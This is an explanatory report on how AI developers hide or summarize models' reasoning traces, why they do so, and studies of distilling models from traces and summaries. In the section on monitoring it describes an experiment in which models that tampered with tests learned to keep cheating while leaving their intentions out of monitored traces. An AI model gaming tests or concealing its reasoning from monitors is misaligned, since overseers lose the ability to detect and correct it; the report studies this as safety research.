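# Hidden and Summarized Reasoning Traces: What Outsiders Cannot Learn About Reasoning Models

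## What is a reasoning trace, and what do outsiders see in its place?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it gives an answer. The raw trace, or raw chain of thought, is the full, unedited text of that reasoning. OpenAI introduced an early reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and wrote in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that it had decided to show users a model-written summary and withhold the raw trace. Anthropic and Google now do much the same. A person who asks one of their current models a hard question gets an answer, a bill that covers the reasoning, and sometimes a summary of the reasoning. Researchers, auditors and customers who want to know why the model gave that answer have to work from these.

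### How a model comes to write a trace

Language models read and write tokens, which are small chunks of text. A short, common word such as "the" is usually one token, while a longer or rarer word may split into two or more. Dartmouth's *AI Tokens General Guide* puts the average at roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word, and Anthropic gives about 3.5 English characters for its Claude models. To produce text, the model uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

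An ordinary chatbot begins its answer with the first token it generates. A reasoning model generates a working text before its answer, and this text may run to tens of thousands of tokens. The working text helps because every token in it becomes input for the tokens that follow, so the model can write down an intermediate result and later use it, check it or discard it.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes in detail how training produces this behavior. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models for download, started with a general language model and gave it a template that asked for reasoning between one pair of tags and an answer between another. The model made 16 attempts at each training question. A program then scored each attempt on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning was inside the right tags, but nobody graded the reasoning itself.

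The training method, a form of reinforcement learning, turns those scores into changes in the model. It computes an "advantage" for each attempt by comparing it with the other attempts at the same question:

advantage = (score of this attempt − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts reach the right answer, that a right answer earns one point, and that all 16 use their tags correctly. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely, with limits on how much a single update can change the model. The 1.7 applies to the whole attempt, including any step in the trace that was mistaken or didn't contribute to the answer.

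With this training, the model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high school students. Its responses grew steadily longer, although the scoring program gave no points for length. At one stage the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent, as the model began to recheck earlier steps. The traces also became hard to read, and some mixed English and Chinese.

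For the R1 model that followed, DeepSeek-AI directly rewarded the trace for the share of its words that were in the intended language, accepting slightly worse performance to make the text readable. A separate safety score covered both the reasoning and the answer. OpenAI argued against this kind of training for o1, saying that if it wanted to monitor the chain of thought for signs of trouble, it could not also train it to comply with policy or please users. Raw traces from different developers may therefore differ in kind as well as in content, depending on whether the developer rewarded the trace for looking good.

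Users can influence how much a model reasons through an effort setting, but the setting doesn't show them the reasoning. Anthropic's setting ranges from "low", where the model skips reasoning on simple tasks, to "max", where only the overall cap on output limits the length of its reasoning. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes the setting as soft guidance, and no level guarantees that the model will write a trace.

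### What comes back to the user

A reasoning model's developer may send back up to five things.

| Item | What it is | Can the user read it? | Does the model read it on the next turn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | The full text of the reasoning, as the model generated it | Only where the developer returns it or the user runs the model | Depends on the model and on whether it used tools |
| Reasoning summary | A shorter text, usually by a second model (the summarizer), that the developer shows in place of the raw trace | Yes | No, at Anthropic |
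| Encrypted reasoning block | The raw trace in a form that only the developer can read | No, though the user's software can store it and send it back | Yes, after the developer decrypts it, on models that keep earlier reasoning |
| Reasoning-token count | The number of tokens that the developer reports, and bills, for the reasoning | Yes | No |
| Final answer | The text that addresses the user's question | Yes | Yes |

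DeepSeek's hosted service, the main exception among the developers here, returns the chain of thought as readable text in a field beside the answer, according to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters can be downloaded, can also read the raw trace on their own machine. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google give the user the other four items, and the summary only on some settings.

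### One response, field by field

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of documentation for programmers, gives an example in which a program sends Claude Opus 5.5 a request for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest whole number that divides both. The request sets the "display" option to "summarized". The response contains a thinking block and then a text block.

The first field to look at is the one named "thinking". In the example it names the Euclidean algorithm, which divides repeatedly and carries the remainder forward, and then goes through it:

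1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
462 = 3 × 147 + 21
147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The last nonzero remainder, 21, is the greatest common divisor. The text block then gives the user an explanation by the same method.

Despite the field's name, these lines are a summary of the model's reasoning written by a different model, and no display setting returns the raw chain of thought, according to Anthropic. (An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did return its full reasoning, according to a 2025 version of Anthropic's *extended thinking*.) The same page also shows a response to the same request arriving piece by piece, and its summary opens with a full sentence, "I need to find the GCD". The two runs may have produced different traces, or the summarizer may have worded two similar traces differently, and a user who received both summaries could not tell which had happened.

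The summary comes with a field named "signature", a long string of letters and digits that holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. Anthropic tells programmers not to try to interpret it and to send it back unchanged when the conversation continues. The company's server can then decrypt it and verify that Claude produced it. The user's computer therefore already has the raw trace, but not the key needed to decrypt it.

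If the program had not set the display option, the response would have left out the summary too. The default is "omitted" on Opus 5.5 and most of Anthropic's other recent models. In Anthropic's sample of such a response, which comes from a different request, the thinking field is empty, but the signature is still there and a one-sentence answer follows. Anthropic says it offers this setting because the answer starts to appear sooner if the server does not send a summary first.

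An empty field therefore does not mean that the model did no reasoning. When a model skips reasoning, the response has no thinking block. Text in the field may also summarize something other than reasoning. Several recent Claude models write short progress notes for the user between steps of a long task, and under the "summarized" setting, summaries of these notes appear in the same kind of block as summaries of reasoning, with nothing to distinguish them.

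The last part of a response is the usage record, which includes the hidden reasoning in the count of tokens charged to the user. The divisor example has no usage record, but a separate sample from Anthropic lists 25 input tokens and 348 output tokens, of which 312 were thinking, so reasoning made up roughly nine-tenths of the output charge. Users pay for the full trace whether they see a summary or an empty field, and the summary itself is free. The summary for the divisor question is about 80 characters long, perhaps two dozen tokens, and a reader can't tell from it whether the full trace was thirty tokens or three hundred.

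Google also charges Gemini users for the full reasoning, although it sends them only a summary. OpenAI warns that a request can hit its token limit while the model is still reasoning, in which case the user pays for the reasoning but receives no visible text.

### What the model reads on the next turn

A language model does not remember a conversation by itself, so on every turn the system feeds it the earlier text along with the new message. That text includes the final answers from earlier turns but not the token counts, which are accounting data. At Anthropic, it also leaves out the summaries. The server instead rebuilds the original reasoning from the signature, and it ignores anything a programmer types into a thinking field that came back empty. After one exchange, the user may therefore be working from a summary while the model works from the trace.

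Models differ in whether they get their old traces back. Anthropic's Opus models from version 4.5 onward keep the reasoning from all earlier turns by default, while older ones lose it once the user sends a new message. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, unlike its predecessors, also rereads available reasoning from earlier turns by default. DeepSeek ignores the trace from an earlier turn unless the model called a tool, such as a weather service, during that turn. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide to the company's open-weight model, likewise asks programmers to drop the raw trace once the model has given its final answer.

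This matters when researchers ask a model afterwards why it did something. If the earlier trace is gone, the model composes its explanation from the visible conversation alone, though the explanation may still be right.

Developers also restrict where an encrypted block will work, partly to prevent distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Raw traces are useful for this because they include the worked steps, while an answer gives only the result. DeepSeek-AI reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that several smaller models it distilled during that project reasoned better than the ordinary versions. A competitor could try the same with traces from someone else's service. OpenAI removes reasoning blocks when a conversation moves to another organization or to a less capable model, and describes this as one of its safeguards against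 distillation.

### Two gaps

Someone who reads the summary in the divisor example is two steps away from the computation that produced the number 21.

A summarizer can leave out a wrong turn in the raw trace, make a hesitant passage sound confident, or add a thought that the trace never contained. Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas, which may well be true, but users can't check this without the original. In a sample from OpenAI's documentation, a model is asked for the capital of France. The summary of its reasoning is about seventy words long and includes the idea of adding "just a hint of that charm" to the reply, but the reply is "The capital of France is Paris." Readers can't tell whether the model considered this idea and dropped it or the summarizer invented it.

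The other gap is between the raw trace and the computation that produced the answer. For each token, the model does arithmetic on very large arrays of numbers, and the trace is the text this arithmetic produces along the way. Later tokens depend on that text, so a written remainder of 147 can help the model compute the next step. But 1071 and 462 are a common example for the Euclidean algorithm, and a model may have seen the pair many times in training. It could in effect have the answer before writing the first line of division, and the three lines would look the same. Training on final answers does little to rule this out, because the scoring program checks only whether the answer is 21.

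Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects the process that produced the answer, and researchers have to test for it. In 2024, OpenAI said the hidden chain of thought would allow it to "read the mind" of the model, "assuming it is faithful and legible".

Publishing raw traces would close the first gap but would not narrow the second. That gap remains for people who read DeepSeek's traces and for staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google who can read their own models' reasoning in full.

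## What does each developer show, and how has that changed?

In the spring of 2025, outsiders could read raw traces from the leading models of both Anthropic and Google. Anthropic provided them for Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google displayed them for Gemini 2.5 Pro in AI Studio, its browser-based tool for developers. In May both companies switched to summaries. OpenAI had shown summaries since its first reasoning model, so DeepSeek was then the only one of the four still showing raw traces.

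### OpenAI: summaries from the start

OpenAI's announcement of o1 in September 2024 included a few raw traces, which o1-preview, an early version, wrote for several difficult problems. Users got only summaries of the traces for their own questions. OpenAI acknowledged that this had disadvantages, and said it tried to partly offset them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer. That helps someone who wants the ideas more than someone checking the answer, who would want to see abandoned approaches or reworked steps that finished answers seldom include.

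DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with its reasoning visible to users. On February 6, OpenAI began showing a more detailed account of the reasoning of o3-mini, then its newest model. Previously, users had seen only a high-level overview, and according to TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), this made it hard for developers to follow the model's logic and adjust their prompts. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*, also connected the change with R1, which is consistent with the timing.

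The new text was still not the raw trace. Mezha.Media's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3 mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025) quotes a post from that day by OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, "These aren't the raw CoTs but it's a big step closer" (CoT means chain of thought). Brown also wrote that in OpenAI's briefings before the release of o1-preview, watching the chain of thought live was usually what made people realize the model was going to be a big deal. Ordinary users of o1 never saw it, and they could not measure how much closer the new summaries came to it.

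OpenAI continued to show only summaries for its next models, o3 and o4-mini. In August 2025 it released its open-weight model, gpt-oss. It asked companies that host gpt-oss to return the raw trace unless a request excludes it, but said its own hosted models would not offer raw traces "for the time being".

Programs that use those models through OpenAI's API (the interface for sending requests to a model) receive even a summary of the reasoning only if they ask for it, according to the June 2026 version of OpenAI's API guide, *Reasoning models*. They can ask for a concise or a detailed summary, though not every model supports both, or choose "auto", which selects the most detailed summarizer available for that model. For its latest models, OpenAI may also require the customer's organization to be verified first.

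OpenAI's API doesn't always return a reasoning summary when a user requests one. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user listed a response from o3 in August 2025 that contained 12 empty reasoning summaries.

Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, noticed a broader change on July 9, 2026, when their usual reasoning summaries disappeared. OpenAI's software was putting a stray code marker where the text should have been. After someone announced a fix, a user in *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries* sent GPT-5.6 Luna the same puzzle through Codex and through the paid API, requesting a detailed summary each time. The puzzle was to find the one counterfeit among 12 coins, and say whether it is heavy or light, in three weighings. Codex returned five headings, such as "Analyzing second weighing outcomes for 12-coin puzzle",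 with no text under them. The paid API returned whole paragraphs summarizing a trace of 2,588 tokens.

The test ran only once on each route, and the Codex request included an extra delivery option that may have cut the summaries short, so the test doesn't identify the cause. Still, what a person can see of a model's reasoning may depend on which OpenAI product they use, even when the model and the requested level of detail are the same.

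### Anthropic: from raw text to an empty field

Anthropic initially did the opposite, announcing in *Claude's extended thinking* (February 24, 2025) that it would make Sonnet 3.7's thought process "visible in raw form". It expected this to make answers easier to check, and noted that its researchers had used contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answer to identify possible deception. The post also listed drawbacks, including the risk that attackers would use the text to plan ways around the model's safeguards. Anthropic called the display a research preview that it would reconsider for later models.

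Even then, if a trace included material with a high potential for harm, on a topic such as cyberattacks or dangerous weapons, Anthropic encrypted that part and told the user that the rest of the thought process was not available. It explained to developers that their programs would receive a separately labeled block in place of the encrypted part. Readers could therefore tell that something was missing and roughly where, which they can't do with a summary.

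When Claude 4 followed on May 22, Anthropic switched to summaries of the reasoning. The company told the press it wanted to "preserve visibility for users while better securing our models", according to Axios' *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (2025).

The change looked small at first, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* said that only about 5% of thought processes were long enough to need condensing by a smaller model. The rest would be shown in full. Users who needed raw traces for advanced prompt writing could ask the sales team about a new "Developer Mode".

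Condensing only 5% of thought processes could still have removed a lot of information, because Anthropic condensed the longest ones. If 95 of 100 traces were 500 tokens long and the other five were 20,000 tokens each, those five would contain about two-thirds of the reasoning text. Long traces also tend to come from hard problems and long tasks, where an outsider would most want to know what the model did.

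Programmers could easily have missed the switch because Claude 4's summaries arrived in the same field that had held Sonnet 3.7's raw trace. Anthropic listed easy migration between the two models as an advantage. A researcher who ran the same script on both would have compared raw Sonnet 3.7 text with Claude 4 text that another model might have rewritten.

Anthropic's position stayed much the same for the rest of 2025. In September it published a system card, a report on tests and risks, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Users of that model saw the raw text up to a certain length and a summary of the rest, but the vast majority of traces were short enough to appear in full. In October Anthropic still directed customers to its sales team in the "rare cases" where they needed full output from a Claude 4 model.

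By November 2026 most of this access was gone. Anthropic had once said that most traces came through in full, but it now tells programmers that "what you see is never the raw chain of thought". It's unclear when it stopped showing short traces in full. Its instructions on summaries no longer include the invitation to contact sales, though the company may still make private arrangements. Sonnet 3.7 is also no longer on the list of models that accept Anthropic's reasoning settings, so researchers probably can't get new raw traces from that model through Anthropic.

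Newer Claude models show less of their reasoning by default. When reasoning is on, Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models return a summary by default, and its first few lines are more detailed than the rest. Claude Mythos Preview's summaries lack the detailed opening and condense the trace from the first token. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and every later model also omit the summary by default, so 14 of the 19 models on Anthropic's November 2026 list return an empty field unless the program requests a summary. On eight of those 14, including Opus 5.5, customers can't turn reasoning off.

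In August 2026 Anthropic added a test version of another display option, "updates", which leaves the reasoning field empty but fills in the progress notes. In Anthropic's example, a model fixing a login problem reports that it has found the cause and is about to edit a file. Such notes are useful to someone watching an agent work, but they are a different kind of evidence from the text a model produces while reaching a decision.

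### Google: the "massive regression"

Google withdrew Gemini's raw thoughts in two steps. It first removed them from the API, so programs could no longer collect them, but developers could still read them in AI Studio. In May 2025, it replaced them there with summaries.

Developers objected in a Google forum thread titled *Massive Regression*. They had been using the raw text to find where an answer went wrong. One wrote that without it he couldn't accurately diagnose any issues. Another wrote that he now had to guess why the model had failed, and kept getting stuck in frustrating loops as he tried to fix things. A third had relied on the raw text to tune agentic workflows, in which a model carries out a series of tasks by itself. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported these complaints and noted that visible reasoning had been one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's main advantages over OpenAI's o1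 and o3.

Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, replied in the thread, "I hear that you all want raw thoughts, the value is clear". He also thought it reasonable to want them in the API. But he disagreed with those who blamed the summaries for worse answers. He said the model still reasoned in full and the system produced the summary afterwards, so the change was "purely cosmetic" as far as the model's performance went.

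Whether the summaries were a loss depended on where a person used Gemini. The API had returned no reasoning text for months, so summaries were an improvement there, and Kilpatrick presented them as one. In the consumer app, he argued, summaries made for a better product because very few people read the raw thoughts, though he didn't give a number. For AI Studio, however, he said the developers' case for raw thoughts made "perfect sense" and that bringing them back was "something we can explore". He expected that raw thoughts might become a critical requirement for all AI systems, as models do more of their work during reasoning and people need to follow it.

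A product manager for the Gemini API added in *Massive Regression* that the team had weighed many pros and cons. The manager promised developers early notice of future changes and asked them to help get the summaries to the right level of detail, which is difficult now that they no longer have the original traces for comparison.

The complaints came from developers who chose to post, and none of them shows how often a raw trace led to the right fix. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI professor at Arizona State University, told VentureBeat that most users can't make sense of the raw text. He mentioned a simple planning problem for which DeepSeek-R1 wrote 30 pages of what he called "pseudo-English". That supports Kilpatrick's view of the consumer app better than it answers the developers, because someone whose program failed at a particular function can search 30 pages for the function's name, which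 a summary might leave out.

Kilpatrick's remark about AI Studio was not a promise, and Google's API still sends only a summary of the reasoning. Around the time of the change, Google also introduced "thought signatures", its version of the encrypted reasoning block. This gave Gemini developers a summary and an encrypted block, much as OpenAI and Anthropic provide.

### Current practice

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now differ mainly in how hard it is to get a summary. After Google's change, VentureBeat suggested two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, for businesses that wanted the full reasoning text.

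| Developer or model (date of the information) | Raw trace | Summary | What the user gets by default | Reasoning-token count | Route to fuller access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, hosted models (June to November 2026) | No | On request, at more than one level of detail | No summary | Yes | Verification may be necessary for summaries, and does not unlock raw traces |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and later models (November 2026) | No | On request | An empty field | Yes | None in the current instructions |
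| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier (November 2026) | No | Yes, with more detail in the first few lines | A summary, once reasoning is on | Yes | Sales team, as of October 2025; none in the current instructions |
| Google, Gemini (mainly staff statements of 2025) | No | On some settings | A summary, in the Gemini app | Yes | Staff were open to restoring raw thoughts in AI Studio |
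| DeepSeek, hosted service (undated documentation) | Yes | Not needed | The raw trace, in a field beside the answer | The user can count the visible text | Not needed |
| Open-weight models such as gpt-oss, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B (2025) | Yes | Not needed | The raw trace, unless a hosting company leaves it out | The user can count the visible text | Download the model and run it |

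## Why do developers withhold raw reasoning, and do the reasons hold up?

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it gave four reasons for hiding the model's traces. It wanted to monitor them, and it did not want users to see text it had not trained to follow its policies. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage but explained neither. Anthropic and Google later withdrew their own raw traces for partly overlapping reasons. Each reason supports some withholding but does not by itself justify keeping the full text from everyone.

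### User experience and sensitive content

When OpenAI cited user experience, it may have meant that few people want to read pages of reasoning, as Google later argued about its own app. That justifies showing a summary first, but not refusing the raw text to a programmer who asks for it.

A more serious reason to withhold traces is that they may contain sensitive content. A model may work through part of a dangerous recipe in its trace before refusing the request. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, add that traces may contain confidential instructions, the developer's safety policies or private details from the context. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, cite a report that summaries stop models from leaking passwords and access keys memorized from their training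 data.

How far this justifies hiding traces depends on who would read them. A shopper using a store's chatbot should not see the store's confidential instructions, but the store wrote them and loses nothing by reading them in a trace. For dangerous material, Anthropic's partial encryption of Sonnet 3.7's traces was a narrower remedy than hiding whole traces, but it needs a filter that catches every harmful passage. A summary omits most of the trace, so it would probably leave out a password that the filter missed.

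### Monitoring, and the pressure to clean up a trace

In its monitoring argument, OpenAI assumes that once a developer trains a model to produce traces that please readers, those traces no longer reliably reveal warning signs, such as a plan to manipulate the user.

An experiment at OpenAI in 2025 supports that premise. Baker and colleagues penalized models during training for "bad thoughts" in their traces, meaning statements of an intention to misbehave. The models kept misbehaving, but their traces no longer contained such statements.

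The scoring method explains how this can happen. Suppose a model learning to write programs earns one point when its program passes the tests, and some attempts cheat by tampering with the tests. If announcing a cheat carries a one-point penalty, an attempt that does so scores zero, the same as an honest failure, while an attempt that cheats without mentioning it keeps its point. On problems the model can't yet solve honestly, silent cheating is the only way to score, so training makes it more likely.

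Developers could leave traces untrained and still show them to the public, so the argument for hiding them depends on what developers would do when people complain. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, an essay from the AI newsletter Asimov's Addendum that favors more disclosure, interprets OpenAI's position to be that showing traces would give the company an incentive to moderate them in training, and the model could then learn to leave the bad thoughts out. With a summarizer, the developer can apply its standards to the summary and leave the trace alone. DeepSeek's history is consistent with this worry, since it shows users its models' traces and also trained R1's for readability and safety.

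However, the penalty caused the damage in the experiment, and the damage would have been the same no matter how many people could read the result. A developer can publish a trace without rewarding or penalizing its content in training. OpenAI accepted public exposure of raw traces when it released gpt-oss, so it evidently does not consider exposure ruinous in every case.

The experiment is good evidence for leaving traces untrained. It supports hiding them only if a company that showed its traces would give in to public pressure and train them, which the experiment did not test. That is plausible for a consumer product with hundreds of millions of users. It is much less plausible when the traces are shown only to a few dozen researchers under a confidentiality agreement, who are unlikely to cause a scandal over an offensive sentence. Hiding traces also undermines the argument's own aim, because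 outsiders can't check whether the developer has kept its promise to leave them untrained. If a company started training its traces to sound harmless, its summaries would look much the same as before.

### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

OpenAI's other reason was competitive advantage. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI did not want other models to train on reasoning work it had paid for. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has since stated this concern openly. Its brief *Adversarial Distillation* calls reasoning traces a prime target because they reflect how a model reaches an answer.

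Distillation usually trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's text one token at a time. For each question, the training program computes a loss:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability the student gave to the first token of the teacher's text, p₂ is the probability it gave to the second token after seeing the first, and so on to the last. Training adjusts the student to reduce the loss, which raises the probability it gives to the teacher's text.

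In the earlier example of the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the teacher's text might be only "21". The student can then reduce its loss by memorizing the answer for that pair, which won't help with the next pair. If the text includes the three lines of division, the student also has to predict 147 after "1071 = 2 × 462 +" and 21 after "462 = 3 × 147 +". Every problem of this type uses the same kind of step, so the practice carries over.

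Zhang and colleagues measured the difference that traces make, using DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher because its traces are readable. Their student, Alibaba's small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, initially scored 28.3% on JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems. Training on R1's answers alone lowered the score to 21.6%, while training on its traces and answers raised it to 43.7%. Traces gave no such advantage to a second student, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on a programming test, where its score fell from 13.1% to about 10% with either kind of training.

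### What the companies allege

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude's abilities on an industrial scale. It alleged that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms of service.

| Accused developer | Alleged exchanges | What Anthropic says the operation targeted |
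|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning on varied tasks, grading of answers, and uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use in long tasks, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use in long tasks |

Two of the three campaigns allegedly targeted Claude's reasoning. Anthropic says that DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed and to write that reasoning out step by step. Moonshot allegedly tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces in a later phase of its campaign. Anthropic says that MiniMax, which accounted for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges, targeted coding and tool use, and does not mention any attempt to obtain traces. A copier can learn a good deal about coding from the code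 that a model produces.

Anthropic says it identified the developers with high confidence from internet addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It described this evidence but didn't publish the records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Anthropic also has a stake in the conclusion, since it competes with these developers and used the same post to argue for US controls on chip exports. Lichtenberg (2026) reported the accusation in Fortune as part of a long-running debate over the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

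OpenAI had made a similar accusation eleven days earlier. In a February 12 memo to a congressional committee, it alleged that DeepSeek had continued to take material from ChatGPT over the past year, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China. Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Arámburo quote OpenAI's charge of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work. OpenAI said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees getting around its access restrictions through third-party services that disguised the source of requests. DeepSeek and the Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to NDTV.

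DeepSeek first faced accusations of this kind in early 2025, when it released R1. Javaheri and colleagues describe those accusations as "later rebutted", citing a Nature paper by DeepSeek's own team and Nature's news report on it. They say the allegations resurfaced in 2026. If DeepSeek did learn from o1, whose traces were hidden, it presumably learned mostly from answers and summaries.

The US government has since sided with the companies. In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that foreign campaigns produce models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, and can strip out safeguards (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Lawfare doubted that the White House's plan would worry Chinese developers. It also noted Google's claim of an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini.

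On September 8, the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation. It names six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). CyberScoop quotes the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy.

Anthropic reported more campaigns the same month in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to a news report carried by WDEZ, Anthropic accused seven China-based labs and attributed the largest operation to people linked to Alibaba.

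If the allegations are true, hiding traces did not stop developers from trying to copy Claude. It is harder to tell whether hiding them made the copies worse, because some of the accounts may have received raw text. Anthropic's February post does not date the campaigns, and Anthropic was still showing most of Sonnet 4.5's traces in full as late as September 2025.

### Copying without the hidden trace

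Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech tested whether someone copying a model needs its hidden reasoning at all. Their method, Trace Inversion, uses the readable traces of an open-weight model to train an "inversion model", which writes a plausible trace from a question, an answer and, if available, a summary. They gave the inversion model answers and summaries from OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.4 mini, and trained the two student models on the resulting traces.

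They ran the test with example traces from two open-weight models, R1 and a much weaker 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. The weaker model represents the case of a copier who has no strong model to learn from. The table gives the students' scores in percent on JEEBench and on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The scores in the top row come from the experiment with R1 as teacher, which used the same students.

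| What the student trained on | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8 | 1.6 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| The weak model's own traces | 63.2 | 19.7 | 48.8 | 11.3 |
| Reconstructed traces, using the weak model | 73.2 | 31.6 | 48.3 | 16.8 |
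| R1's own traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |
| Reconstructed traces, using R1 | 76.0 | 43.7 | 52.4 | 19.9 |
| Reconstructed traces, using R1, without summaries | 71.8 | 41.6 | 47.2 | 16.6 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that hiding traces does not prevent users from stealing a model's reasoning ability. The student models did far better after training on the reconstructed traces than after training on GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries. But the answers and summaries are weak baselines. Llama's score on MATH500 fell from 42.1% to 13.0% after training on the answers of a model that scores 91.4% on the same test. Wrong answers can hardly explain that drop, so the training probably disrupted the way Llama sets out its work.

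The gains are smaller when measured against the students' scores before training. With the weak model as the source, reconstruction added 3.3 points to Qwen's JEEBench score and 0.2 to Llama's. With R1 as the source, it added 15.4 points to Qwen's score, but a copier could have got the same gain from R1's own traces, which anyone can read. Llama did better on both tests with R1's own traces than with reconstructed ones. On programming problems, none of the reconstructed traces from GPT-5.4 mini raised either student above its starting score.

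R1 is roughly as good as GPT-5.4 mini on the two tests in the table and better at programming, so it's unsurprising that R1's own traces held up so well. Zhang and colleagues expect reconstruction to help most when the closed model is much stronger than any model the copier can download. OpenAI and Anthropic worry about that situation, but the study approximates it only by giving the copier a deliberately weak model.

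The researchers also measured how much a copier loses without the original traces. Treating R1's traces as hidden, they reconstructed them with the weak model and compared training on the reconstructions with training on the originals. Qwen's JEEBench score rose from 28.3% to 36.3% with reconstructed traces and to 43.7% with the originals, so reconstruction recovered about half of the gain. Without summaries, the score reached only 29.7%, less than a tenth of the gain.

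Summaries therefore revealed a lot in that test, and withholding them as well would have removed most of the copier's benefit. But in the GPT-5.4 mini test, where R1 supplied the examples, Qwen scored only 2.1 points lower on JEEBench without summaries. GPT-5.4 mini's summaries are typically about a quarter as long as the traces, so an inversion model has plenty to work from. Money is not much of an obstacle, at least on this scale, since 10,000 answers and summaries from GPT-5.4 mini cost the researchers about $173.

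### What happens when the copier keeps training

Zhang and colleagues tested their student models right after distillation, but Javaheri and colleagues at Oxford and Tübingen argue that a serious competitor would follow distillation with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training DeepSeek used for R1. They found that this extra stage can erase the protection a defense seemed to give.

Copied traces only have to make the student model succeed occasionally, because reinforcement learning can take over from there. The advantage compares each attempt's score with the group average, so if a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and all of them fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has only about a 1.6% chance of getting at least one right answer in 16 tries. If distillation raises the chance per attempt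 to 5%, the chance of at least one right answer rises to 56%.

Javaheri and colleagues tested this on a small Llama model with three billion parameters. They summarized a larger open-weight model's reasoning traces from mathematics problems, then had a weak off-the-shelf model expand the summaries into full-length reasoning. Right after distillation, the student trained on expanded summaries did worse than the one trained on the original traces. After reinforcement learning, the two did essentially equally well on the harder problems, and both beat a student that had skipped distillation.

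They then repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. For these models they had the real hidden traces, which Zhang and colleagues lacked. They obtained the traces through a security flaw, which they reported to the companies. Students trained on expanded summaries again scored about the same as students trained on the original traces. This is the most direct evidence so far that a copier loses little by working from summaries instead of full traces. However, it covers only mathematics and very small student models, and frontier companies train models with orders of magnitude more parameters.

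The same researchers tested a defense called antidistillation sampling, which alters the teacher's text so that a student learns badly from it. At settings that cut the teacher's performance by 10% or 30%, the student caught up after reinforcement learning. Only a setting that cut the teacher's performance by 86% did lasting damage to the student, and no company could sell a model that impaired.

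*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) describes a less destructive version. The method, TARS, deletes the sentences in a finished trace that most influence what follows, beginning with those that express doubt, plan the next step or check earlier work. The final answer stays the same, and the edited trace still reads smoothly. Hartman and colleagues report that student models consistently learned less from such traces, but given the result of Javaheri and colleagues, the effect may not last through further training.

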